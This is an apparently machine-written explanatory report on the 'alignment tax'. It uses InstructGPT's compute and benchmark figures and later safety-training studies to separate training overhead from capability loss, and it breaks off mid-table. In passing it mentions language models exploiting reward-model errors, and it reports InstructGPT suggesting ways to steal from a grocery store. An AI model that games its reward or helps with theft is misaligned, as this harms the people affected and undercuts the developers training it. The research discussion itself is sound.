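# Training Overhead and Capability Loss in Estimates of the Alignment Tax

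## What an alignment tax is and what costs it includes

An alignment tax is any extra cost of producing or using an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Most writers on the subject call a system aligned if it tries to do what the people who build or use it want. The cost can take several forms. Training overhead is the extra compute, data, labelling and staff effort needed to produce the aligned model. Capability loss is how much worse the finished model does on a task than the unaligned alternative. Schedule delay is the extra calendar time before release. A developer can face any one of these without the others, but most published figures are a single number, usually a change in score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

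### Origin of the term

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on alignment, used the term "alignment tax" in his talk "Current work in AI alignment" at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Wiktionary lists the talk as the earliest known use and reports that Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. He called the gap the tax, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary accordingly defines the term as a cost to an AI's capabilities and leaves out money and time.

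Yudkowsky had written about the extra development time that alignment would require. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry lists his February 2017 page, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, as further reading, though Christiano may have had other texts or conversations in mind. On that page, Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas about AI capability and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every possible shortcut. He proposed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less, so the two-year figure applies once the reckless project needs more than four years. He argued from analogies and a list of expected extra tasks. NASA, he noted, has managed almost bug-free code on some projects at a hundred times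 the usual cost per line, and a careful AI project would need monitoring components, longer tests and human checks that limit how fast anything can proceed. The analogies make some delay very plausible but give much less support for the 50% figure in particular.

Later definitions list the different costs together. The *Alignment Tax* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much alignment writing appears, counts increased developer time, extra compute and decreased performance, and warns that "tax" does not mean only money. The page then describes two extremes. Under "No Tax", a developer loses no performance by aligning the system, so the page concludes that there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", the developer loses all performance, and alignment is impossible in practice. The "No Tax" conclusion does not follow from the page's own definition, because a developer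 who loses no performance may still have paid for months of labelling and compute, which is a reason to skip the work.

The essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022) also lists delay, expense and lower performance. It notes that the tax is hard to measure because developers learn its true size only after they discover their mistakes, and perhaps not even then. According to the EA Forum entry, Christiano was less concerned with measuring the tax than with what to do about it. People can find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate, or they can reduce it by making algorithms easier to align.

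### How developers align a language model

Most measurements of the tax concern large language models, which developers train in stages, each with its own bill.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a broad sample of the internet. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, whether or not that answers the user. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

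Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the pretrained model to reproduce them. The model learns the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions from these examples.

A reward model is a second model that predicts human preferences. Labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score each answer. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeller would prefer the first to the second.

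In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the whole sequence to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

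The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, keeps the trained model close to its starting point. A reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that chases its scores without restraint will exploit its errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference model, often the SFT model. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise on average is

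r(x, y) − β · log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, q is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the restraint. With β at zero the model is free to go wherever the reward leads. With a very large β it hardly moves.

*DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty for models that learn long chains of reasoning, arguing that they have to diverge far from the initial model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) counters that this argument often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, and keeps the penalty because it stabilizes training.

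Reasoning models also make training overhead harder to measure. Lambert describes RLHF as more expensive than supervised fine-tuning in compute, data and time, so it is an obvious candidate for training overhead. But he also lists a newer kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards models on tasks with checkable answers in order to improve their performance on those tasks. A laboratory's total spending on post-training therefore pays for capability as well as alignment, and the total alone doesn't show how much went to alignment.

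### Three ways of dividing the cost

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a March 2020 post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes competitiveness in performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, and cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less than they do "to build and/or operate". It is date-competitive if its makers can create it sooner than the competitors, or not much later. Kokotajlo had searched the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on alignment, and found that people who wrote "competitive" usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both. To show why date should be a separate category, he imagined a race in which the first system past some threshold of ability gains control of the future. A project would lose that race if its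 system took 100 days longer to build, even if the system were twice as capable and half the price.

Two months later Evan Hubinger, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished two kinds of competitiveness for judging plans for safe AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines training competitiveness as whether a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". It defines performance competitiveness as whether the finished product would satisfy the use cases for advanced AI, such as filling the economic niches people want it to fill.

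Hubinger argues that training a reinforcement learning agent in a rich simulated or real environment could cost far more than plain language modelling, because the agent has to gather its own data by acting and learns little from each sample. But he considers the comparison moot if nothing cheaper can produce powerful AI. That seems right, and it applies to measured taxes too. An overhead counts against a method only if a cheaper one can produce a comparable system.

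Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, proposed the division closest to how a developer would track these costs. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a performance tax as the drop in some capability from an unaligned model to a more aligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researcher time, compute and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This time adds up because a team works in sequence. It collects prompts and demonstrations, fine-tunes, collects comparisons, trains reward models, runs reinforcement learning and then runs human evaluations, and most of these steps need some iteration and debugging.

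| Author | Training overhead | Capability loss | Schedule delay | Where the fit is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Cost competitiveness | Performance competitiveness | Date competitiveness | Cost includes running the system; the comparison is with rivals |
| Hubinger | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness | Training competitiveness | One pass-or-fail test covers both expense and time |
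| Leike | Development tax | Performance tax | Time-to-deployment tax | He also restates the performance tax as a running cost |

Kokotajlo's and Hubinger's terms describe how a system compares with others, while an alignment tax is the difference between two versions of one developer's work. An efficient company could have a large alignment tax and still undercut its competitors, while a badly run one could have almost no tax and still be uncompetitive on cost. Hubinger's test of training competitiveness also has no units, and it does not distinguish between a team that loses its lead by running out of money and one that loses it by running out of time.

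Leike's terms map almost one to one, except that he prefers to express the performance tax as extra computation at the time of use. If the aligned model needs T% more compute per task to get back from Z′ to Z, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers so its operator can keep the better one has a 100% tax. Leike says that writing four answers on a tenth of all tasks makes the tax 40%. Counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%; his figure is right if the four answers come on top of a first attempt. Under either count, this measure expresses the loss of quality as extra computation when the model is used, rather than as a lower score or extra training.

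He also considers whether the development tax should include the work of the whole alignment research community. That work could count as a cost of some future, far more capable AI, but he would not charge it to present models, which do not need a solution that scales indefinitely. This is the sensible rule for an estimate about one model, though a method with a low development tax may depend on research by others that the estimate leaves out.

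### Notation and baselines

Let K0 be the cost of producing the baseline, the model a study compares with the aligned one, and let S0 be the baseline's score on some task. The aligned model costs K1 to produce and scores S1. Training overhead is K1 − K0, and capability loss is S0 − S1. When the aligned model scores higher than the baseline, capability loss is negative and the result is a negative tax.

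An estimate that covers only training overhead or only capability loss leaves the other unknown. Suppose a baseline model takes 100 units to train and scores 80 points. Method A produces an aligned model that takes 102 units and scores 77, while method B produces one that takes 120 units and scores 80. B appears to have no alignment tax if only scores are reported, and A appears clearly better if only training overhead is reported. Extra training can sometimes recover lost points, so the two quantities are not entirely separate, but a developer choosing between A and B still needs both numbers and a way to weigh points against training units.

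Technical papers often define the tax by the score alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's result on a general evaluation suite minus the result after safety training. This is S0 − S1 with a pretrained baseline, and it omits K. Canale (2026), in the single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, separates the two quantities. "Effort to target" is the safety-training data or compute needed to bring a model's rate of violations below a chosen level, and "capability cost" is the capability lost in the process. Canale uses "alignment tax" only for capability cost. His definitions also hold fixed how safe the model ends up, which K and S omit. Without a fixed safety level, a method can show a small overhead and a small loss because it changed the model very little.

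Canale also asks researchers to specify the reference state for every measurement, meaning the model that alignment work starts from. Both differences depend on that choice, and researchers can choose from several baselines.

The most common starting point in definitions is a model that has only been pretrained. With this baseline, K1 − K0 includes all of post-training, and S0 − S1 mixes the effect of safety training with the effect of learning to answer questions at all. A pretrained model may give the right answer but bury it in stray text, as Llama did in Lambert's example, which lowers S0 and makes the aligned model look better by comparison. Ouyang and colleagues partly corrected for this in their human evaluations by also testing GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt.

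An instruction-tuned baseline has already had supervised fine-tuning, so if the aligned model starts from it and adds RLHF, the overhead includes only the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. A helpful-only model has been trained to assist users but not to refuse harmful requests, so using it as the baseline comes closer to isolating the tax from harmlessness training. A compute-matched baseline receives the same extra training compute as the aligned model but uses it only to improve capability. K1 and K0 are then equal in compute by design, though labelling and staff costs may still differ, and S0 − S1 measures the capability the developer gave up by using that compute for alignment.

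Some studies compare two aligned models. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a controlled pair with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One model learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned "safe completion", which centres on the safety of the answer itself. Comparing their scores shows which method reduces capability less, but measuring the full tax of either would require a third model with no safety training. The paper also compares two released systems, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, training data and overall capability as well as in safety training, so any of these could explain a gap between their scores.

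## InstructGPT, a study that reported both costs

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are long out of date, but the 2022 study behind them still helps separate training overhead from capability loss. Ouyang and colleagues published compute figures for the aligned model and its baseline and tested both on the same benchmarks. They also trained two versions of the aligned model, one of which used extra compute to recover scores that the other had lost. Comparing the two versions makes it possible to estimate how much of the overhead went toward reducing the loss.

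### How OpenAI built the models

The team started from pretrained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test of how well candidates spotted sensitive content and agreed with the researchers' rankings. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. Most of the ranking prompts, and all of the reinforcement learning prompts, came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model in OpenAI's web interface.

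The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. Ouyang and colleagues also use "PPO" to mean the models trained with only the reward and the KL penalty. Their "PPO-ptx" models also trained on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, and "InstructGPT" usually refers to these. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers for all three model sizes. The team had found larger reward models less stable, and one with 175 billion parameters would have required much more compute.

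"Aligned" had a narrow meaning in this project. When contractors labelled training data, they put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The finished models mostly did what users asked, even if it was harmful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the 175B model suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. The study therefore measures the training overhead and capability loss from teaching a pretrained model to follow instructions, and gives almost no information about those from teaching a model to refuse.

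### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

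Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline, so GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt is a fairer comparison. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best set of examples. The 175B InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against this prompted GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues report that the result for the 1.3B model also held. Two hours is very little effort compared with what went into training InstructGPT, so better examples might have narrowed the gap further.

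The test prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier model of the same kind. The results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse there. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers.

Human feedback evidently improved GPT-3 in ways that fine-tuning on public language tasks did not. The team also trained the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of such tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

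These percentages measure the benefit OpenAI got for its money, on prompts much like those its customers sent. They don't measure capability loss or training overhead.

### The compute bill

Ouyang and colleagues give their compute figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

| 175B model | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
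|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

The two fine-tuning figures add up to just under 1.8%. This is consistent with OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), in which the company claimed that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining.

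The sum only approximates the compute used by a single pipeline. OpenAI trained the supervised model in the table on 16 passes through the demonstrations and used it mainly for comparison. Reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, which OpenAI trained on two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The paper does not specify whether the 60 petaflop/s-days include training that starting model, though this would have taken little compute either way.

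Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the cost of alignment is "modest relative to pretraining". They argue that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment at the time than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. The preference results support this claim for those tasks but don't establish it for the several tasks on which the aligned model got worse.

### Scores lost and recovered

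The paper's main text lists four public tests on which reinforcement learning lowered scores. SQuADv2 consists of questions about a passage, including some whose answers aren't in the passage. DROP also has questions about a passage, but answering them requires steps such as counting or comparing numbers. Both use an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, and the score is the percentage it gets right. The fourth test, French-to-English translation, is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

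The appendix gives scores for each test with no worked examples in the prompt and again with a few. These are the results for the 175B models, with losses calculated from the published scores:

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss, PPO | Loss, PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | None | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 20.62 | 4.45 |
| SQuADv2 | A few | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 17.80 | −0.18 |
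| DROP | None | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 14.45 | 12.30 |
| DROP | A few | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 7.49 | 1.93 |
| HellaSwag | None | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| HellaSwag | A few | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| French to English | None | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 14.76 | 4.64 |
| French to English | A few | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 13.35 | 3.17 |

Without pretraining text mixed into its training, the PPO model lost about a third of GPT-3's score on French translation and more than half on DROP without worked examples. The PPO-ptx model, which did mix in pretraining text, recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation. It scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, so the measured tax there was negative.

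DROP is the exception. PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the loss with a few worked examples in the prompt, but only 15% without them. The format of the answers may explain the difference. F1 penalises extra words, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for a correct answer, and worked examples show it how short the answer should be. The fully supervised model fits this explanation, since it scored 15.79 without examples and 35.85 with them, slightly above GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the model may really have become worse at the task without examples.

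OpenAI said in its announcement that it had not had to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic language tests. The DROP and translation scores contradict that. The paper is more careful and reports that PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. For the 175B model, it lags on SQuADv2 only when tested without worked examples.

The measured tax also depends on the choice of tests. With worked examples, the PPO model's score also fell from 45.38 to 36.00 on QuAC, a test of question answering in conversation, and PPO-ptx raised it to 46.99. On RTE, a test of judging whether one statement follows from another, the score rose from 61.4% to 71.1% with PPO and to 76.5% with PPO-ptx. An average over all the tests would make the tax look smaller than the four in the table do. Two summarisation tests in the appendix can't be included in such an average because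 their rows are identical in every column, so at least one is probably a copying error.

Before the repair, the PPO model's loss with worked examples was largest at 175B on all four tests in the table. On SQuADv2 it lost 10.75 points at 1.3B, 9.99 at 6B and 17.80 at 175B, and on translation it lost 9.72, 5.53 and 13.35. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially since the 6B model lost least on both tests. The team also tried only two learning rates at 175B because compute was limited, so poorer tuning could account for some of the difference. After the repair, the losses had no consistent relation to model size.

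### How the pretraining mix works

PPO-ptx adds one term to the usual quantity that RLHF maximises, the reward minus the KL penalty:

r(x, y) − β · log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] + γ · log p(z)

The first two terms are unchanged. The reference q is the supervised model that training started from, and OpenAI set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.02.

In the third term, z is a passage drawn at random from the data used to pretrain GPT-3, and log p(z) is high when the model predicts that passage well. This term is the same objective used in pretraining. OpenAI set its weight, γ, to 27.8 for PPO-ptx and to zero for PPO. The terms are on different scales, so 27.8 does not mean that pretraining text counted 27.8 times as much as reward.

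The program computed one update to improve the reward and another to improve prediction of the pretraining text, then applied their sum to the model.

Ouyang and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty alone did not fully restore the 1.3B model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2. They set γ to zero, used the original GPT-3 as the reference model and raised β as far as 2.0, which is 100 times the normal setting. The reward also fell significantly. A γ of 20 or more restored both scores at that size with only a small drop in reward.

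The two terms probably have different effects because they apply to different text. The KL penalty covers only the model's answers to customers' prompts. Over 96% of the training data was in English, and few of those prompts would have resembled a reading test or a French translation exercise, so the model could stay close to its starting point on ordinary requests while its other skills deteriorated. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material, so training on it preserves those skills directly.

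Even with the mix, when the team doubled the length of reinforcement learning on the 1.3B model, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's but drifted slightly below them as training continued. The longer training therefore increased both the overhead and the capability loss.

Adding the pretraining mix in PPO-ptx may also have undone some of the alignment the project was meant to produce. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the 175B GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% for PPO and 68.9% for PPO-ptx. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, PPO scored 58.8% and PPO-ptx only 31.5%. These are automatic scores, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic measure overstated the PPO models' gains, so the real gap may be smaller.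 They also warn that pretraining text can bring back undesirable behaviour it contains. The mix hardly changed labellers' general preference, but comparing PPO and PPO-ptx on capability and compute alone would miss a possible loss of truthfulness.

### What the repair cost

The 60 petaflop/s-days cover the whole PPO-ptx run, and Ouyang and colleagues do not say how much went to reinforcement learning and how much to pretraining text. They report their settings in enough detail to make an upper estimate of this split. The following calculation is original to this report.

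The run had 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer. For every episode, the model also trained on eight pretraining examples. The models could read about 2,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so an example could be at most 2,048 tokens long. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with 175 billion parameters, that gives

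256,000 × 8 × 2,048 × 6 × 175 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10^21 operations,

or about 51 petaflop/s-days. The paper does not give the length of the pretraining examples, and the result is proportional to it:

| Assumed length of each example | Compute for pretraining text | Share of the PPO-ptx run | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens (the maximum) | 51 petaflop/s-days | 85% | 1.4% |
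| 1,024 tokens | 25 petaflop/s-days | 42% | 0.7% |

The same method gives a rough figure for the rest of the run. Prompts and answers could each be up to about 1,000 tokens long. For each token, writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter, checking it against the reference model takes another two, and training takes six more. If every episode had the maximum length, this part would take about 11 petaflop/s-days. Adding the 51 for pretraining text gives a total of 62, close to the published 60.

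The published compute for supervised fine-tuning also matches a count that assumes full-length examples. The team trained on 12,725 demonstrations 16 times, which would take 5.1 petaflop/s-days at 2,048 tokens each. The paper reports 4.9. The real examples averaged about 450 tokens, so OpenAI may have padded them to full length or counted them as if it had. With two close matches, the 85% figure fits the published total better than the 42% figure does, though the matches could be a coincidence.

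Ouyang and colleagues report one measure of the repair's overhead. Training with eight pretraining examples per episode took twice as long as training with none, so the pretraining mix accounted for half of the training time. Its share of the operations could be larger, because during reinforcement learning the model writes its answers one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than training on existing text. Reinforcement learning can therefore take half the time with far fewer than half the operations.

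On the upper estimate, reinforcement learning without the mix would have used about 9 petaflop/s-days, or a quarter of one per cent of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Adding the mix multiplied this by between six and seven. With the mix, the 175B model regained about 18 points on SQuADv2 and 10 on translation when the prompt included worked examples. The final overhead was still small next to pretraining, so adding the mix looks worthwhile for OpenAI. But a developer could not have had both the small capability loss of PPO-ptx and the tiny overhead of plain PPO, because they belong to different models.

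OpenAI chose eight pretraining examples per episode as a compromise between training speed and performance on pretraining text. With four, the model often got worse at predicting that text as the run went on. In preliminary experiments with 32, people rated the model's answers more highly, but training took several times as long. The training overhead and capability loss reported in the paper therefore depend partly on how much training time the team was willing to accept.

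### Costs outside the compute figures

The compute table covers two finished training runs but leaves out the reward model and all the experiments that led to the final settings. At 175B, the team tried five learning rates for supervised fine-tuning and two for reinforcement learning. If both PPO-ptx runs were completed, they would have used about 120 petaflop/s-days in total, or 3.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and compute, including experimental runs, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3, but don't say what fraction.

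In the reproducibility and research ethics checklist in the paper's conference version, Ouyang and colleagues answer "No" when asked whether they reported total compute, and "No" on labellers' hourly wages and total pay. OpenAI's August 2022 strategy statement, *Our approach to alignment research*, puts the human feedback at about 20,000 hours. That is ten years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, or 500 hours for each of 40 contractors. The paper has 20 authors but doesn't show how long any of them worked on the project.

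Leike gives the only overall figure, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His "pretty rough" guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He includes the software for RLHF, hiring and managing labellers, compute, and researchers' effort. The range is roughly 3 to 11 times the 1.8% share for compute, but Leike compares whole development budgets, while the 1.8% compares only training runs. He co-led the project and was in a good position to judge, but he doesn't show the underlying figures, and his range is wide. His estimate is best read as evidence that labour and engineering cost more than the final training runs.

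Leike adds that most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model. A team needs the same software and much the same labelled data to align a model ten times larger. If the alignment cost stayed fixed while the pretrained model became ten times more expensive, his estimate of 5–20% would fall to 0.5–2%. But compute would increase, because each training step takes more operations in a larger model. He also expects developers to spend more on aligning an expensive model, for instance on a larger team. So neither his percentage nor the compute share applies directly to a later system.

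The benchmarks also had gaps. Some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the pretrained models, and OpenAI admitted that it had not noticed this from public tests. The tests mainly measured losses in classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customer use. The complaints about creativity concerned open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57%. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of the creativity loss, so its size is unknown.

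The paper does not report schedule delay either. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reports that the pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote the post, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three months by reusing data and code. He cautions that this speedup may not last, because people will struggle to judge the work of more capable models and developers will need new methods to train them.

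OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 during the nine months of work, and in January 2021 it released an early InstructGPT model trained only on demonstrations. The models that became the default a year later used the same human feedback as those in the study, but OpenAI notes that it trained them with a slightly different method. The delay would have cost the company far more if it had withheld GPT-3 until the aligned version was ready.

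## What before-and-after benchmark scores measure

Most published estimates of the alignment tax use a simpler design than OpenAI's. Researchers score a model on some benchmarks, give it alignment training, score it again and call the difference the tax. This design takes few resources and is easy to repeat. But the result depends heavily on the starting model and on how researchers average the scores, and a lower score does not always mean the model has lost a skill.

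### The score-difference formula

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* puts the score-only definition described earlier into a formula:

tax = Φ(pretrained model) − Φ(safety-trained model)

Φ is a model's score on a general set of tests. The formula has no term for training overhead, so it leaves out the extra time the paper's own method takes compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way of training reasoning models to be safe, defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance, or zero if performance does not fall. If this rule were applied to each test separately, gains on some tests would not offset losses on others. A model that gained two points on one test and lost two on another would have an average change of zero but an average tax of one point. Random variation alone would therefore produce a positive average tax.

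*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This definition assumes that the loss is inevitable, which should be tested by measurement instead.

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) tries to replace the benchmark difference with a quantity that a researcher could calculate before training. The theory treats safety and each capability as directions in the model's internal representation of text. If the angle between safety and a capability is α, that capability's tax rate is τ = cos²α. If training can move the representation by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves the capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). At 60 degrees, τ is 0.25, so a developer could get 87% of the maximum safety gain without changing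 the capability.

Young writes that any safety gain requires a capability loss when τ is 1, but Young's own equations imply this only if the two directions are opposed. If they coincide, the safety gain equals the capability gain, and both improve together. τ is 1 in both cases because the cosine is squared, so it measures how closely safety and a capability are linked but not whether improving one harms the other. The theory also assumes that models store concepts as straight-line directions, and Young does not claim earlier experiments as evidence for it. For now, the evidence consists of benchmark differences.

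### How the baseline changes the figure

The formula above starts from a pretrained model, but the experiments in the same paper start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Meta and Alibaba had already trained these models to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The reported losses therefore come from adding more safety training to a finished chat model.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, also measured from an instruction-tuned baseline. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They tested this baseline, then aligned it by sampling several answers to each prompt, keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuning on the selected answers. The tests covered reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and common-sense questions. As the reward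 rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores improved at first and then declined. Stopping early would therefore have shown a gain in common sense (a negative tax), while training longer would have shown a smaller gain or a loss.

Reasoning models give a more dramatic example. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and a developer can add safety training after the reasoning training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question comes with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each refusal follows a long chain of thought that varies from example to example.

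The accuracy benchmarks were AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). A separate test put 1,000 harmful prompts to each model, and an automated judge counted the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
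| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues use s1.1-32B as the baseline and report an average loss of 30.91 points for DirectRefusal and 7.09 for SafeChain. With Qwen-32B-Instruct as the baseline, DirectRefusal loses 8.27 points and SafeChain gains 15.55. The s1.1 baseline is the right one for isolating the effect of safety training, while the Qwen baseline suits a developer who wants to know whether reasoning and safety training together were worth doing. Reasoning training had also raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, so part of the safety training went to reversing that increase.

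The two losses also came with different levels of safety. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, while the SafeChain model still gave nearly twice as many as Qwen-32B-Instruct. On LIMO32B, another reasoning model built from Qwen, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score from 49.49 to 41.41, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The score-difference formula gives a tax of about eight points here, although the training did not improve safety on this test.

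These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues caution that safety training by reinforcement learning might give different results. The models are also small by current standards, so the losses may not be the same size in the systems that large laboratories sell.

### How averaging changes the figure

A single tax figure usually averages several tests, and the method of averaging can determine the result. For example, the individual scores for the gradient projection method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* give quite a different impression from the headline average.

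The idea behind the method is that a safety update may disturb parameters that the model also uses for other things. In each training step, the gradient gives the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the error fastest, and the program moves the opposite way. The researchers calculate gradients on 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, to estimate which directions matter for general ability. They then subtract from the safety gradient whatever lies along those directions:

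g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions to protect, and g′ is the gradient the program uses. To a first approximation, a small step along g′ leaves the error on the helpful and truthful examples unchanged. The approximation holds only near the current parameters, so the program recalculates U at regular intervals.

The table shows Qwen2.5 7B Instruct before and after supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

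| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With gradient projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable results) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| HHH (choosing helpful, honest, harmless answers) | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 |
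| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 |
| Mean of the six | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

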